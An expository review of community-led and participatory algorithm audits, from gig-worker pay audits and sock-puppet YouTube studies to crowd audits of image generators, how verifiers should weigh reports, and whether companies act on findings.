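Shipt's new system paid 57 cents more per order on average, but about 41% of the workers earned less under it, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week. Anyone who saw only the average could have believed Shipt's claim that the new system was fairer.

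Organisers recruited the workers and published the results to challenge what Shipt had said. Their headline, *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, went further than the evidence, because the data came from 140 volunteers in a workforce of about 200,000. Calacci and Pentland had hoped that workers could run such audits themselves, but when they published their paper, no group had used the tool without researchers.

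### Evidence for a union's bill

A drivers' union in Colorado wanted data to help it persuade legislators. In 2023, it had campaigned unsuccessfully for a state law on transparency in ride-hailing. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal figures, while the union had only stories and screenshots, which companies could dismiss as cherry-picked.

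*FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the union and researchers chose what to measure. Members first complained about bonuses that seemed designed to be out of reach. Studying these bonuses would have required drivers to photograph offers that disappear after 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. An organiser then suggested the "take rate", the share of each fare that the company keeps. Drivers could provide this information from past trips through a website, so they didn't have to record anything while driving.

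Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed more than 76,000 trips, an average of about 1,700 each. That is enough to describe these drivers' work in detail, but 45 volunteers can't represent all of Colorado's drivers. The union used the resulting estimates of the take rate to argue for a bill requiring transparency about what drivers earn and passengers pay. Colorado's governor signed it in June 2024, and *FareShare*, a paper about a related tool for drivers who have lost their accounts, notes that the state has enforced it since February 2025. Organisers told Calacci and colleagues that FairFare had influenced both the bill's wording and its passage.

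| | Uber audit | Shipt Calculator | FairFare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of records** | Legal access requests | Screenshots sent by text | Trip histories shared through a website |
| **Volunteers** | 258 drivers | 140 workers | 45 drivers |
| **Records** | Over 1.5 million trips | 5,271 orders | Over 76,000 trips |
| **Main question** | Did pay fall after dynamic pricing? | Did the new system pay less than the old formula? | What share of the fare does the company keep? |
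| **Organisers' use** | Campaigning and legal action | Challenging Shipt's public statements | Arguing for a state law |

### When people have no records to give

Drivers at least know that an algorithm sets their pay. *Community-led AI Audits*, a January 2025 guide by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum of the Spanish group Eticas Foundation, sets out a method for communities that may know much less about the system. In the first six of its nine steps, the auditors and the community choose a system, study its context, map who is involved, find out what information they can legally obtain, build alliances and design the audit method. They then collect the data, analyse it and make recommendations. The guide advises them to plan the audit around what they intend to do with the results, such as bringing a lawsuit.

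Eticas used interviews to audit RisCanvi, which estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Almost no data on the system was public. Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, helped find people to interview, earned their trust and conducted interviews. The prisoners whose lives the scores affected were the least aware that the system existed. Prison staff didn't know how it worked and didn't feel able to contradict it.

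Testing the outputs alone would not have revealed either problem. The interviews can't show how many staff felt this way, but they cast doubt on any assurance that a human makes the final decision. The statistical half of the audit had to rely on substitute data, so it gives weaker evidence about the scores themselves.

For another audit, Eticas needed people with Down syndrome to test Azul, an insurer's software that estimates age, weight and smoking habits from a face scan and then quotes a price for life insurance. Cedown Jerez, a local Down syndrome organisation, recruited them. The participants mainly contributed data, so they had less influence over the audit than Uber's drivers had over theirs.

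### Simulating a child on YouTube

Parents and other caregivers in Kyrgyzstan worry that YouTube is teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) is an audit based on this worry, which members of the team had heard in earlier fieldwork. The team used "sock puppets", fake users whose searches and viewing imitate those of real people, so no family had to hand over a child's viewing history. Research assistants from a university in Bishkek, the capital, labelled the language of 10,741 videos that YouTube had offered.

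Given equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz search terms, YouTube favoured Russian videos, especially on subjects that interest children. A simulated child who had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons generally got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a user with no history. The results were similar in Bishkek and in a village where people rarely speak Russian. The researchers also looked for ways families could counter this, and found that sharing a device between generations reduced the proportion of Russian videos.

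The audit supports the caregivers' suspicion, but sock puppets only show what the system outputs, so it doesn't explain the odd result with the cartoons. YouTube may have recognised the viewer as a child and chosen from a mostly Russian stock of children's videos, or may have given the language too little weight.

The researchers repeated the audit in Algeria, where they might have expected to find a preference for French, the former colonial language. YouTube mostly recommended Quran recitations, and the researchers couldn't interpret this result because they didn't know what local people were worried about. In the Kyrgyz audit, caregivers had supplied that knowledge, while the researchers ran the tests.

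### Donating conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot's users already have a record of what it told them. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects these records along with the user's opinion of them, since a transcript alone can't show whether an answer was useful to the person who asked for it. The user pastes in a link to a ChatGPT conversation, describes it, says what they wanted from it and how it went, and gives it a score out of five.

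In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports. Twelve were unusable because the link to the conversation had stopped working. The students gave the remaining 194 conversations an average score of 4.19, but reported some kind of failure in 45 of them (23.1%). One student noted that about 10% of the answers in a long conversation were inaccurate but still gave it a four, which a company looking only at the score would count as a success.

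Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those with a single question. People often ask again because the first answer was bad, so the difference doesn't show that asking more questions causes failure. But companies that treat long conversations as a sign of satisfaction may be misreading them.

The students chose which conversations to report, so the 23.1% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails them. They may have reported more of the bad conversations because those were memorable, and they couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample from people who agree to it. The researchers also admit that they wrote the form and the failure categories themselves, although they argue that a community should decide what to measure. The students had less say in the questions than the 15 drivers at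 the Uber session.

### Privacy and the view from outside

The records that make these audits possible could also harm the people who donate them. Some of the Uber files covered nearly a decade of a person's working life. Shipt was some workers' only employer, so their screenshots could reveal their entire income. Eticas is using a dataset of where Roma communities live in Spain to study whether ride-hailing companies serve them worse, but someone could also use it to target those communities.

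Protecting data donors makes an audit harder for others to check. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend publishing only summaries or artificial samples, and letting people apply to see the original data. This is sensible, but a small non-profit must then guard sensitive files and decide who may see them, which a company would leave to a legal department.

Even a complete set of donated records doesn't show how the software reached its decisions. Drivers at the Uber session suspected the software offered them fewer jobs after they turned some down. Uber's chief executive has told investors that the company focuses on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Uber says it doesn't adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use past refusals to personalise pay.

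The audit can't show who is right. Two drivers may earn different amounts for similar trips because of where they were, when they accepted or what the software had inferred about them. The clearest test would be to compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same job at the same moment, but 258 drivers out of 100,000 will seldom include two who were offered the same job.

Worker Info Exchange has now taken the question to court. After sending Uber a formal legal demand in November 2025, it filed a claim in Amsterdam in September 2026 relating to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, Worker Info Exchange alleges that Uber unlawfully used profiling to set pay and allocate work. Uber rejects the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the drivers' lawyers can ask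 for the records of offers that the drivers couldn't collect themselves.

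## Who takes part, and whose judgement counts when they disagree?

The Uber drivers who pooled their records were auditing their own pay. Most of the people who tested WeAudit and its successor were students, who had less at stake. The "We" in WeAudit stands for people affected by AI systems, particularly those from marginalised communities. Deng et al. chose students to avoid burdening those communities with an early prototype, so the study can't show how well the site works for the people its name refers to.

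Companies also struggle to reach affected people. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners who had involved users in audits. All 12 had trouble recruiting the groups they wanted, and six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing relationships with users. An American company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries were offensive. Another team tried to list every combination of identities it should consult and was overwhelmed by the number of categories.

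### Sixteen people at a conference

Going through an existing community makes recruitment easier. Queer in AI, an organisation for queer people who work on AI, ran a 90-minute audit at the EurIPS research conference in 2025. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe how 16 attendees split into four groups, each with one imaginary system to examine:

- a therapy chatbot for queer young people
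- a free chatbot that sells advertising based on what users reveal about themselves
- a filter that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- the work of labelling hateful material to train such filters

Each group had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet about possible harms at five stages of a system's life, from defining the problem to evaluation. The worksheet sorted harms into four types that researchers had developed for risks to children online: content, conduct, contact and contract. "Contract" covers the terms on which people use or work on a system, such as an unreadable privacy policy.

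The therapy group worried that a chatbot trained on transcripts from a profession with little diversity would learn the attitudes that had driven queer people away from therapy. But they thought the chatbot might be worth the risk for someone who couldn't safely see a supportive therapist. The image group asked who had defined "sexually explicit", and by whose norms. All four groups traced harms to how developers define a problem and collect data, before there is a model to test.

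The agreement between the groups is less impressive than it sounds, because they all had the same worksheet, which included the question "Who decided this problem needs solving?" Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that it may have led them to similar answers. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare the audit with a non-participatory one of the same systems, so they can't show that the participants found anything a technical audit would miss. The harms participants identified were consistent with those in published research. A fairly easy test would be to give the same worksheet to researchers with similar technical backgrounds who aren't queer, and compare the answers.

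The participants worked in fields such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy, and the organisers didn't survey their demographics. They could speak from experience about being queer, but probably not about being a 15-year-old with only a chatbot to talk to.

### Teachers who disagreed about pineapples

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) worked with people closer to the system. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers now use AI to prepare lessons. In March 2025, 22 teachers from two elementary schools on O'ahu attended one-hour workshops and received a $40 gift card each. They had volunteered to stay after school, and all but one had used AI, so teachers who avoid it were barely represented. No pupils or cultural practitioners took part.

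The teachers had five main concerns about how AI represents Hawai'i: factual errors, superficial references, Western versions of history, a lack of diversity, and the portrayal of Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about Maui that one teacher's class was studying. A generated picture of a "modern classroom" looked to some teachers like one from the 1980s. Others noticed that all the children in generated pictures seemed to be Polynesian, but one teacher guessed that about 30% of the pupils at her school were white.

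The teachers did not all object to the same things. The researchers showed them an AI-written maths puzzle in which friends go pineapple picking near Honolulu. Teachers in one workshop found it shallow and pointed out that pineapples are associated with the colonisation of Hawai'i. They would have preferred taro, which is part of their pupils' lives. Some teachers in another workshop said they "don't see it being biased". Teachers there also saw a botched picture of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, and said they had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher at a different session said new arrivals from the mainland would use the picture "without thinking twice".

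If a platform had asked the second workshop to check a complaint about the stamp, the complaint would probably have failed. Yet an outsider might reasonably have treated these teachers as a single affected group, since they all taught on one island.

Some complaints can't be checked against a single correct answer. Teachers in the Hawaiian-language programme explained that a proverb or story can have several valid interpretations, so they wanted to know who wrote a source and who taught that person. The researchers had planned a general auditing tool for the islands' teachers but dropped the idea after the workshops, because such a tool could erase variation in the local knowledge it was meant to protect.

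### Where the attention goes

People who are free to audit anything tend to pick the same subjects. Of the 205 tags WeAudit's students used for affected groups, 37.1% were for race and 31.7% for gender. More than half of their tags for types of harm were for stereotyping. Nobody combined education with disability, or income with age. This happened even though a chart showed students which subjects others had neglected. Twelve of the 45 said the chart had nudged them towards those subjects, and the student from Pakistan looked into disability because of it.

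The students' reports concentrated on race and gender, but they may still have been right, and the model's faults may be easiest to see there. Faults involving income, for example, are harder to spot because a picture rarely shows what somebody earns. But a developer who decided what to fix by counting reports would be relying partly on what people had thought to test.

On social media, attention also gathers around particular people. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied 17,984 tweets from four cases. The first was the dispute over Twitter's image cropping. The second was ImageNet Roulette, an art project that exposed the offensive labels in a research dataset by applying them to people's photographs. The third was Portrait AI, an app that turned selfies into old European paintings and made people of colour look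 white. The fourth was the Apple Card, whose customers complained that women got lower credit limits than their husbands.

The researchers sorted the tweets by the part they played in the audit:

| Share of tweets | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting an explanation or a test | 6% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Supplying evidence | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
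| Passing on news and information | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Adding social or technical context | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| Reacting emotionally | 69% | 13% | 8% | under 1% |

The researchers labelled 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. The program was right 88% of the time, so the smallest percentages in the results are unreliable. The tweets counted as "evidence" for Portrait AI also include many from people who were just sharing their portraits.

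About 94% of participants in the cropping case posted only once. Li and colleagues ask whether this was "slacktivism", activism that requires nothing of the activist, and defend it, arguing that thousands of short, angry tweets can make a problem hard to ignore. They may be right, though four well-known cases can't show how often outrage gets no response.

The most frequent posters were mostly not the people whose posts spread furthest. In each of the three cases other than Twitter's cropping, only one account ranked in the top ten both for number of posts and for likes and retweets. The ten Apple Card accounts with the widest reach had a median of about 123,000 followers, compared with about 130 for participants outside the top ten. Someone with 130 followers who spots a rare harm needs a better-known person to notice the tweet and understand why it matters. An audit platform can let people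 report harms and be heard without a large following, but its verifiers still have to understand the report.

### How well do outsiders recognise harm?

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested how people without technical training judge systems that mostly don't affect them. They recruited 110 participants online (the paper's demographics section counts 130 responses) and gave each up to three of 13 government systems to assess, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. Participants first watched a short video on AI bias and followed an example in which a fictional social worker audits a hiring system.

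Most people wanted fairness to take account of circumstances. Nearly three-quarters rejected the idea that AI should rely only on objective data, and 90% agreed that it should consider people's needs and well-being. Yet 49.5% agreed that algorithms should stick to their main goals and disregard people's needs, so at least 39% must have agreed with both statements. The researchers suggest that people may have been unsure what a "main goal" was. A platform that asked only one of these questions could get a very misleading idea of what its auditors believe.

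Their judgements of particular systems were more coherent. On a scale of one to five, they rated the risk of a mistake at 4.33 for software that detects immigration fraud and 3.20 for software that manages renewable energy. Their ratings rose with the researchers' severity ratings, but only by about half a point from the mildest to the most severe.

The researchers also asked participants which groups each system might harm. In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group on the researchers' list, but on average they named only about half of them. They usually named race and national origin where these were relevant, but they named gender half the time and parents only 29% of the time.

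However, the researchers' list is an odd standard. Participants who mentioned veterans or sexual orientation got no credit because the researchers hadn't listed those groups for any system. Some may have been guessing, but others may have thought of something the researchers missed, which is the usual reason for asking outsiders.

Jackson and colleagues found that gender, age, income and minority status did not predict how risky people thought a system was. They conclude that public audits should prioritize group deliberation over demographic representation. If they are right, much of the effort companies put into recruiting particular groups is misplaced.

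The study provides little support for this conclusion, because people can agree on how dangerous a housing algorithm is without being equally able to see what it does wrong. The Hawai'i teachers might all have rated "cultural errors in lesson materials" four out of five, and some would still have used the picture of the stamp. Eric's example may also have pushed people towards similar answers. The researchers describe their participants as proxies who may have had no personal stake in the systems.

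### Why a majority vote can hide a real harm

Suppose that only one person in ten can recognise a certain harm, and a platform sends a report of it to five randomly chosen verifiers. The chance that at least three of them recognise it is:

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five verifiers each have an independent 10% chance of recognising a harm, a majority will confirm it about 0.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of them recognises it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Adding verifiers makes the majority rule worse. With 15, the chance of a majority falls to about one in 30,000, while the chance that at least one recognises the harm rises to 79%.

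A clear explanation can change the odds that verifiers confirm a problem. If the report helps six people in ten see the problem, a majority of five verifiers will confirm it 68% of the time. WeAudit relies on this when it asks verifiers whether they understand an objection rather than whether they agree with it. The method fails when the explanation depends on something the author wrongly assumes everyone knows.

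Of WeAudit's 84 verifiers, 55 identified as White, and men outnumbered women by about two to one. Deng et al. suspect that the few reports that made sense to the researchers but not to most verifiers came from marginalised groups with few verifiers. One practitioner in the earlier interviews described the same problem with an imaginary "auditor number 39", the only person to find a sentence offensive. In ordinary labelling work, the practitioner said, a company would throw out that person's answers.

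### Other ways to decide

Number 39 may be right or wrong, and any rule that protects lone voices will let through some false reports. To see how many, suppose a platform receives 200 reports. Twenty describe real harms that one person in ten can recognise, and 180 are baseless, perhaps because the auditor saw a chance difference between two small sets of pictures. An ordinary verifier wrongly accepts one baseless report in 20.

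The platform could instead use a panel from the affected group. Suppose its members recognise 60% of real harms but also accept 20% of baseless reports, because those reports resemble things that have happened to them.

| Rule | Real harms confirmed (of 20) | Baseless reports confirmed (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five ordinary verifiers | 0 | 0 |
| Any one of five ordinary verifiers | 8 | 41 |
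| Majority of five panel members | 14 | 10 |

The panel does best in this calculation only because of the numbers chosen for it. The calculation also assumes that members make mistakes independently. People who share a suspicion will tend to be wrong about the same reports, so extra votes add little protection against error.

Platform operators also need to know who belongs on the panel, but asking people about their sexuality or disability creates a record that could hurt them. WeAudit has a box that auditors can tick when a report bears on their own identity. One practitioner liked it because it made those reports more credible without collecting detailed personal data, but auditors can tick the box even when the report has nothing to do with their identity.

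Even an honest panel may have the wrong members, as the two Hawai'i workshops show. Zhao and colleagues propose tiers of trust, in which newcomers start with simpler tasks and take on harder ones, such as questions of interpretation, once they have earned trust. Somebody has to decide who has earned it. Teachers in one workshop wanted state education officials to oversee the tool, those in another wanted no government involvement, and a third group was interested in leaving oversight to each school.

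Another option is to record the disagreement without settling it. A platform would keep each person's judgement and reasons, so a developer could see that four people found the pineapple puzzle harmless and one explained what plantations had meant for Hawai'i. Five of the ten practitioners who reviewed WeAudit's reports thought such discussion could complement the majority votes their teams used. In one exchange, a student who had compared "angry person" with "angry women" got the reply that the facial expressions were in fact very similar.

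The drawback is that baseless reports stay on the record next to valid ones, and a company can quote whichever opinion suits it. Busy managers may not read the reasons. All 12 practitioners interviewed by Deng, Guo and colleagues said they needed clear numbers to persuade their coworkers. When one had only "a complex story" to offer, a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive".

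It would help to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. The platform can check whether a model draws two groups differently by running the prompts a few hundred times and counting, so that question doesn't need a vote. If this removed nine-tenths of the baseless reports in the example, the any-one-of-five rule would confirm eight real harms and four baseless reports. The remaining disagreements would mostly be about whether something is harmful, and to whom. For those, a record of who objected and why is more useful than a verdict.

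### Paying people who find nothing

Students using WeAudit tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they filed. Some tried far more and filed few reports, but practitioners singled out many of those reports as especially valuable. One practitioner said it would be unfair to pay people only for the reports they submit, but didn't want to pay people who "scam the system by pretending they are exploring".

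Paying per report would also push auditors further towards popular subjects. At $3 a report, an auditor who tries variations on a well-known gender bias might find something to report with every third prompt and earn $1 a prompt. One looking for a rare harm to disabled people might need 15 prompts and earn 20 cents for each, even though the platform needs that work more. A practitioner suggested bonuses for subjects that nobody has covered, which would narrow the difference but still pay nothing for a search that fails.

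Hourly pay is fairer, and the risk of cheating seems manageable because a platform can save every prompt and a reviewer could check a sample to see whether someone had been searching seriously. Failed searches are also useful because they show a developer what people have already tested.

It is less clear how to treat work other than searching, such as discussion. Seven of WeAudit's nine most frequent commenters filed only one or two reports each, and one said they enjoyed the discussion more than the auditing. A practitioner in the earlier interviews wondered whether a company should pay people "for just chatting" or for coming up with hypotheses. Another team had considered paying for good feedback but dropped the idea when it couldn't define "good".

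Some companies offer recognition as well as money. One practitioner's team gave auditors stars and ranked them on a leaderboard, partly by how many other auditors endorsed their feedback. Counting endorsements favours majority views, as a majority vote does, and auditor number 39 would get very few.

With bug bounties, as with pay per report, people who search and find nothing go unpaid. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) cites a proposal to reward valuable information even when no fix is available, but that would help only people who find a problem. The same overview describes an argument that companies have a conflict of interest when they run their own bounties, and that communities should own them. A community could choose to pay for searches that a company would consider a waste, if it could raise the money.

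### Distress

Auditors who look for harmful material are often exposed to it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that the unmet mental health needs of people who test AI models for harmful output are a workplace safety problem. It proposes borrowing safeguards from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, who face similar strains. Volunteers who test an image generator at home may have nobody to ask for such protection, whereas employees can demand it from their employer.

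The people best able to recognise a harm may also be the ones it hurts most. At the EurIPS workshop, the group examining labelling work pointed out that for queer workers, reading abuse of queer people all day adds to the stigma they already face. In countries hostile to queer people, these workers can't explain why they are upset without putting themselves at risk. A panel drawn from an affected group could put its members in a similar position, and if the group is small, the same few people would have to serve repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues warn against leaving marginalised members of a community with most of the auditing.

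WeAudit's tick-box for violent or graphic pictures can warn later readers, but the auditor has already seen the pictures. A platform could let people choose which subjects they work on and stop whenever they like. This is easier if the platform pays by the hour, because paying per report gives auditors a reason to keep looking at upsetting pictures until they find one bad enough to report.

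## Do audit findings lead to changes in the system?

A volunteer who spends an evening looking at and reporting offensive pictures probably hopes that somebody will fix the model. For that to happen, someone with the power to act has to receive the report, believe it and rank it above other work. Engineers then have to change the system and test it again. The company also has to publish the result, or the volunteer will never find out what happened.

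Reports can drop out at every step. If 70% of valid reports got through each of the first four steps, only 24% would lead to a change. The order of the steps can also vary. For example, Twitter's users published their complaints about image cropping before the company had looked into them.

Researchers have followed some collaborative audits further than others:

| Audit or platform | Last step with evidence | What happened |
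|---|---|---|
| Twitter's image cropping | Made public | Twitter published its re-test and stopped cropping standard photographs in its phone apps |
| HAAC | Ranked | Four practitioners sorted the findings by importance |
| WeAudit | Believed | Practitioners found the reports useful, but the model wasn't theirs to fix |
| Uber pay audit | Received | Uber rejected the findings, and the drivers' group has since gone to court |
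| IndieLabel | Received | Reports go to a public database of AI flaws |
| PHAWM Workbench | None yet | Published studies cover the workshops that shaped the tool |

FairFare took a different route, because its organisers used the findings to change the law instead of asking the companies to change their software.

Twitter began showing uncropped photographs before its bias bounty opened, so the bounty's findings could not have caused that change. Users' complaints probably led to it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents the withdrawal of the cropping model and the bounty together as a successful public audit, but the case is weaker evidence for organised platforms than this pairing suggests.

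For WeAudit, the best-documented change was in the auditors. *WeAudit* reports that 17 students answered a follow-up survey four months after the study, and 15 of them said the audit had changed their awareness of how generative AI can cause harm. About half had since looked for bias in systems they used. Their awareness did not change Stable Diffusion, and the students who replied may have been the most interested ones.

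### What companies want from users, and what they fear

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues) reports why 12 practitioners from nine companies involved users in auditing. Their fairness software gave them averages, which couldn't explain why a particular sentence or picture had offended someone. They also wanted to find problems their own teams would miss.

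A third reason, for five of the 12, was to win arguments with colleagues. This mattered most to three people whose official jobs didn't include fairness. One of them worked on a model that predicted who would give money to a client institution. After talking to donors from minority backgrounds, whom the training data largely left out, the team changed how it defined the problem and developed its models. This is the clearest change described in the interviews, though it rests on the practitioner's own account and includes no re-test.

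Another practitioner said that a data scientist's charts about bias were not "a tangible risk to a business owner", and that users' bad experiences worked much better. Yet the practitioners also needed numbers to persuade colleagues. Both kinds of evidence are useful because numbers show how common a problem is and stories show why it matters. If an audit provides only one, a manager who doesn't want to act can ask for the other.

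Six practitioners worried about publicity. One said users had looked for the worst thing a model could produce and turned it into a story for social media instead of reporting it. Leaders on that team also feared that audits would reveal weaknesses to competitors. Another practitioner, whose company had started involving users because of bad publicity, said an audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us".

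The people who receive a report often don't decide what happens to it. Eight of the 12 said that companies put some users' problems ahead of others'. One explained that if researchers at a major institute and a single user at a community college both complained, the business team would have to put the researchers first: "It's all about [the] yelling power of the users." Another said that business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside the product's target audience.

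A lack of evidence can be self-perpetuating. One practitioner wanted to test language software with marginalised communities, but the company's data scientists would not approve the work without large-scale evidence. No such evidence existed, because the company had never counted those communities as users.

Deng, Guo and colleagues recruited people who cared about fairness and had already tried involving users, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies without such people. Audit reports would probably lead to fewer changes there.

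### What has changed since

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. It found little evidence from before 2022 that companies involved users in this kind of work. Studies since 2023 have described product testing by users, and customer-service teams that pass complaints to auditors. Some companies also keep internal databases of failures that users report.

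Most user involvement is still indirect and late. User researchers usually speak for users, after the team has settled a product's main features. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, including studies from both 2019 and 2025.

The figure of 120 counts papers, so it doesn't measure what proportion of companies neglect this work. Researchers relied mainly on interviews in 106 of those papers, observed practitioners at work in three, and ran controlled experiments in two. Such research is good at recording what practitioners think of their employers, but it can't trace a particular user's complaint to an engineer's task list. Much of it also comes from a small group of researchers, since Deng co-wrote the 2023 interview study, WeAudit, HAAC and the review.

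Even a convincing audit report may lead to little change. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) tested whether vivid stories about possible harms could interest practitioners who didn't see responsible AI as their concern. The practitioners thought hard about the vivid stories and skimmed the plainer ones used for comparison. Many later discussed the subject with colleagues. But when the researchers asked what had changed, one person said they had done nothing, another vaguely intended to "use AI more responsibly", and a third had plans but hadn't acted on them.

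### Plenty of tools for measuring, few for following up

Auditors outside companies face a similar gap after they finish testing. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies. They also collected 390 tools, counting checklists and guides as well as software.

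About 190 of the tools help people set or manage standards, and about 120 measure how a system performs. Only about a dozen support advocacy, such as organising a campaign or finding relevant court cases, and two help auditors communicate their results. The list mostly covers English-language tools from Western organisations.

The count probably exaggerates the gap, because an auditor can write a report or call a journalist without special software. But the interviews also suggest a gap. One auditor at a civil society group said it should be "as important to design the consequences and penalties" as to design the audit. Ojewale and colleagues also found no public registry of audit reports. They recommend that auditors publish specific demands along with their findings, since earlier research suggests that demands strongly affect how companies respond.

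Data on publicly reported harms gives some idea of what happens without such pressure. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined the responses to 1,060 incidents involving AI and other automated systems, collected mainly from the news:

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by whoever was responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
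| Change to the system's design or development | 11% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

The responsible party issued a statement nearly five times as often as anyone changed the system. An AI model did most of the sorting and agreed with human coders 87% of the time, so the smaller percentages are rough. Companies may also have made repairs they never announced. But unannounced repairs can't reassure the people who complained, and outsiders can't check that they work.

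Public statements may not help them much either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) looked at responses recorded in another collection, the AI Incident Database, and found only five official statements that a developer or operator had made on its own initiative. None explained what the organisation had learned or would do differently.

### Cover or ammunition?

Some critics argue that companies invite people to take part to make decisions already made look legitimate. Auditors interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues worried about exploiting people or including them as tokens, which researchers call "participation washing". The criticism fits some cases. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check after its advisory council opposed it, and the hosts of AIMLab's pilots had chosen their technology before consulting anyone.

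*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) argues that an audit belongs to a wider process in which the organisation must face consequences or act on the results. Without that requirement, a weak audit can lend credibility to a bad system. Participation by the people the system affects could make this worse, because the company could then claim their approval.

Practitioners who support user audits can reply that people within a company disagree with each other. The three practitioners who worked on fairness without an official role needed users' evidence because their colleagues weren't convinced. Users who refused to take part until a company had proved its good intentions would deprive their best allies there of that evidence.

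Five of the ten practitioners interviewed for *WeAudit* thought that users' expressions of surprise at a report could help developers decide what to fix first. One explained that such surprise showed "people will react to this if someone posts this on Twitter", so developers needn't rely on their own judgement. *WeAudit* criticises this reasoning because it seems to reflect a wish to avoid bad publicity more than a commitment to the people harmed.

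If managers respond to the risk of a scandal, practitioners who want a harm fixed have good reason to mention that risk, as their defenders argue, because the harmed person gets the same repair whether the manager acts out of conscience or embarrassment.

Surprise is a poor guide to how serious a harm is. People who have faced a prejudice all their lives may not be surprised when software repeats it, and outsiders can't be surprised by a harm they don't recognise. A ranking based on surprise will favour problems that are both obvious and new to the general public, such as a ridiculous picture, over a subtle error that keeps disabled people from getting a service.

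Whether audit findings lead to changes also depends on the threat of publicity, which some companies want to remove. If a report "only goes to us", as one practitioner wished, nobody can post it on Twitter, and a manager has less reason to act on it.

A company accused of using user audits as cover could respond by publishing what it did with each report. Suppose it received 100 equally serious reports, of which 20 surprised other users. If it fixed 15 of those 20 but only eight of the other 80, users would have good reason to think that it was mainly protecting its reputation. Similar rates for the two groups would suggest that it took harms seriously even when they wouldn't make news. None of the interview studies provides such figures, so we can't tell from them how often user audits serve as cover. The studies do show that practitioners can use users' evidence, and that whether it leads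 to changes depends heavily on what the company stands to lose.

### Deadlines, protection and independent organising

A practice from computer security could keep pressure on companies to act on audit findings. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, then publishes it if the company doesn't repair it within a fixed period. Deng, Guo and colleagues suggest using this practice for user audits, since it would give practitioners time to respond and users a way to act if the company broke its promise.

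More than 65% of audit practitioners surveyed by Costanza-Chock and others said they lacked a commitment from the organisation to address problems within a set time, according to Ojewale and colleagues.

A deadline is harder to enforce when people disagree about what counts as a repair. A company might add a few smiling faces to its pictures of poor people and say the problem is solved. The two sides could agree on a test at the start, perhaps a measurement of the fix described on WeAudit's form. The company would then have to rerun the prompts after the repair, which practitioners also requested from Park and colleagues. The threat to publish would still work best for harms that interest the public.

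People also need to be able to test a system without fear of punishment. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. It suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but dropped the claim after the commission called it inaccurate. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers, because companies might argue that breaking a website's terms of use counts as unauthorised access. One journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool "insane".

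*WeAudit* calls for a legal "safe harbor" for users, outside experts and other third parties who audit companies' systems. This would be most valuable to people who can't afford a lawyer. But to help researchers like the ones Facebook shut out, it would have to stop companies from closing testers' accounts as well as from suing them. A safe harbor also wouldn't require companies to fix the problems that audits find.

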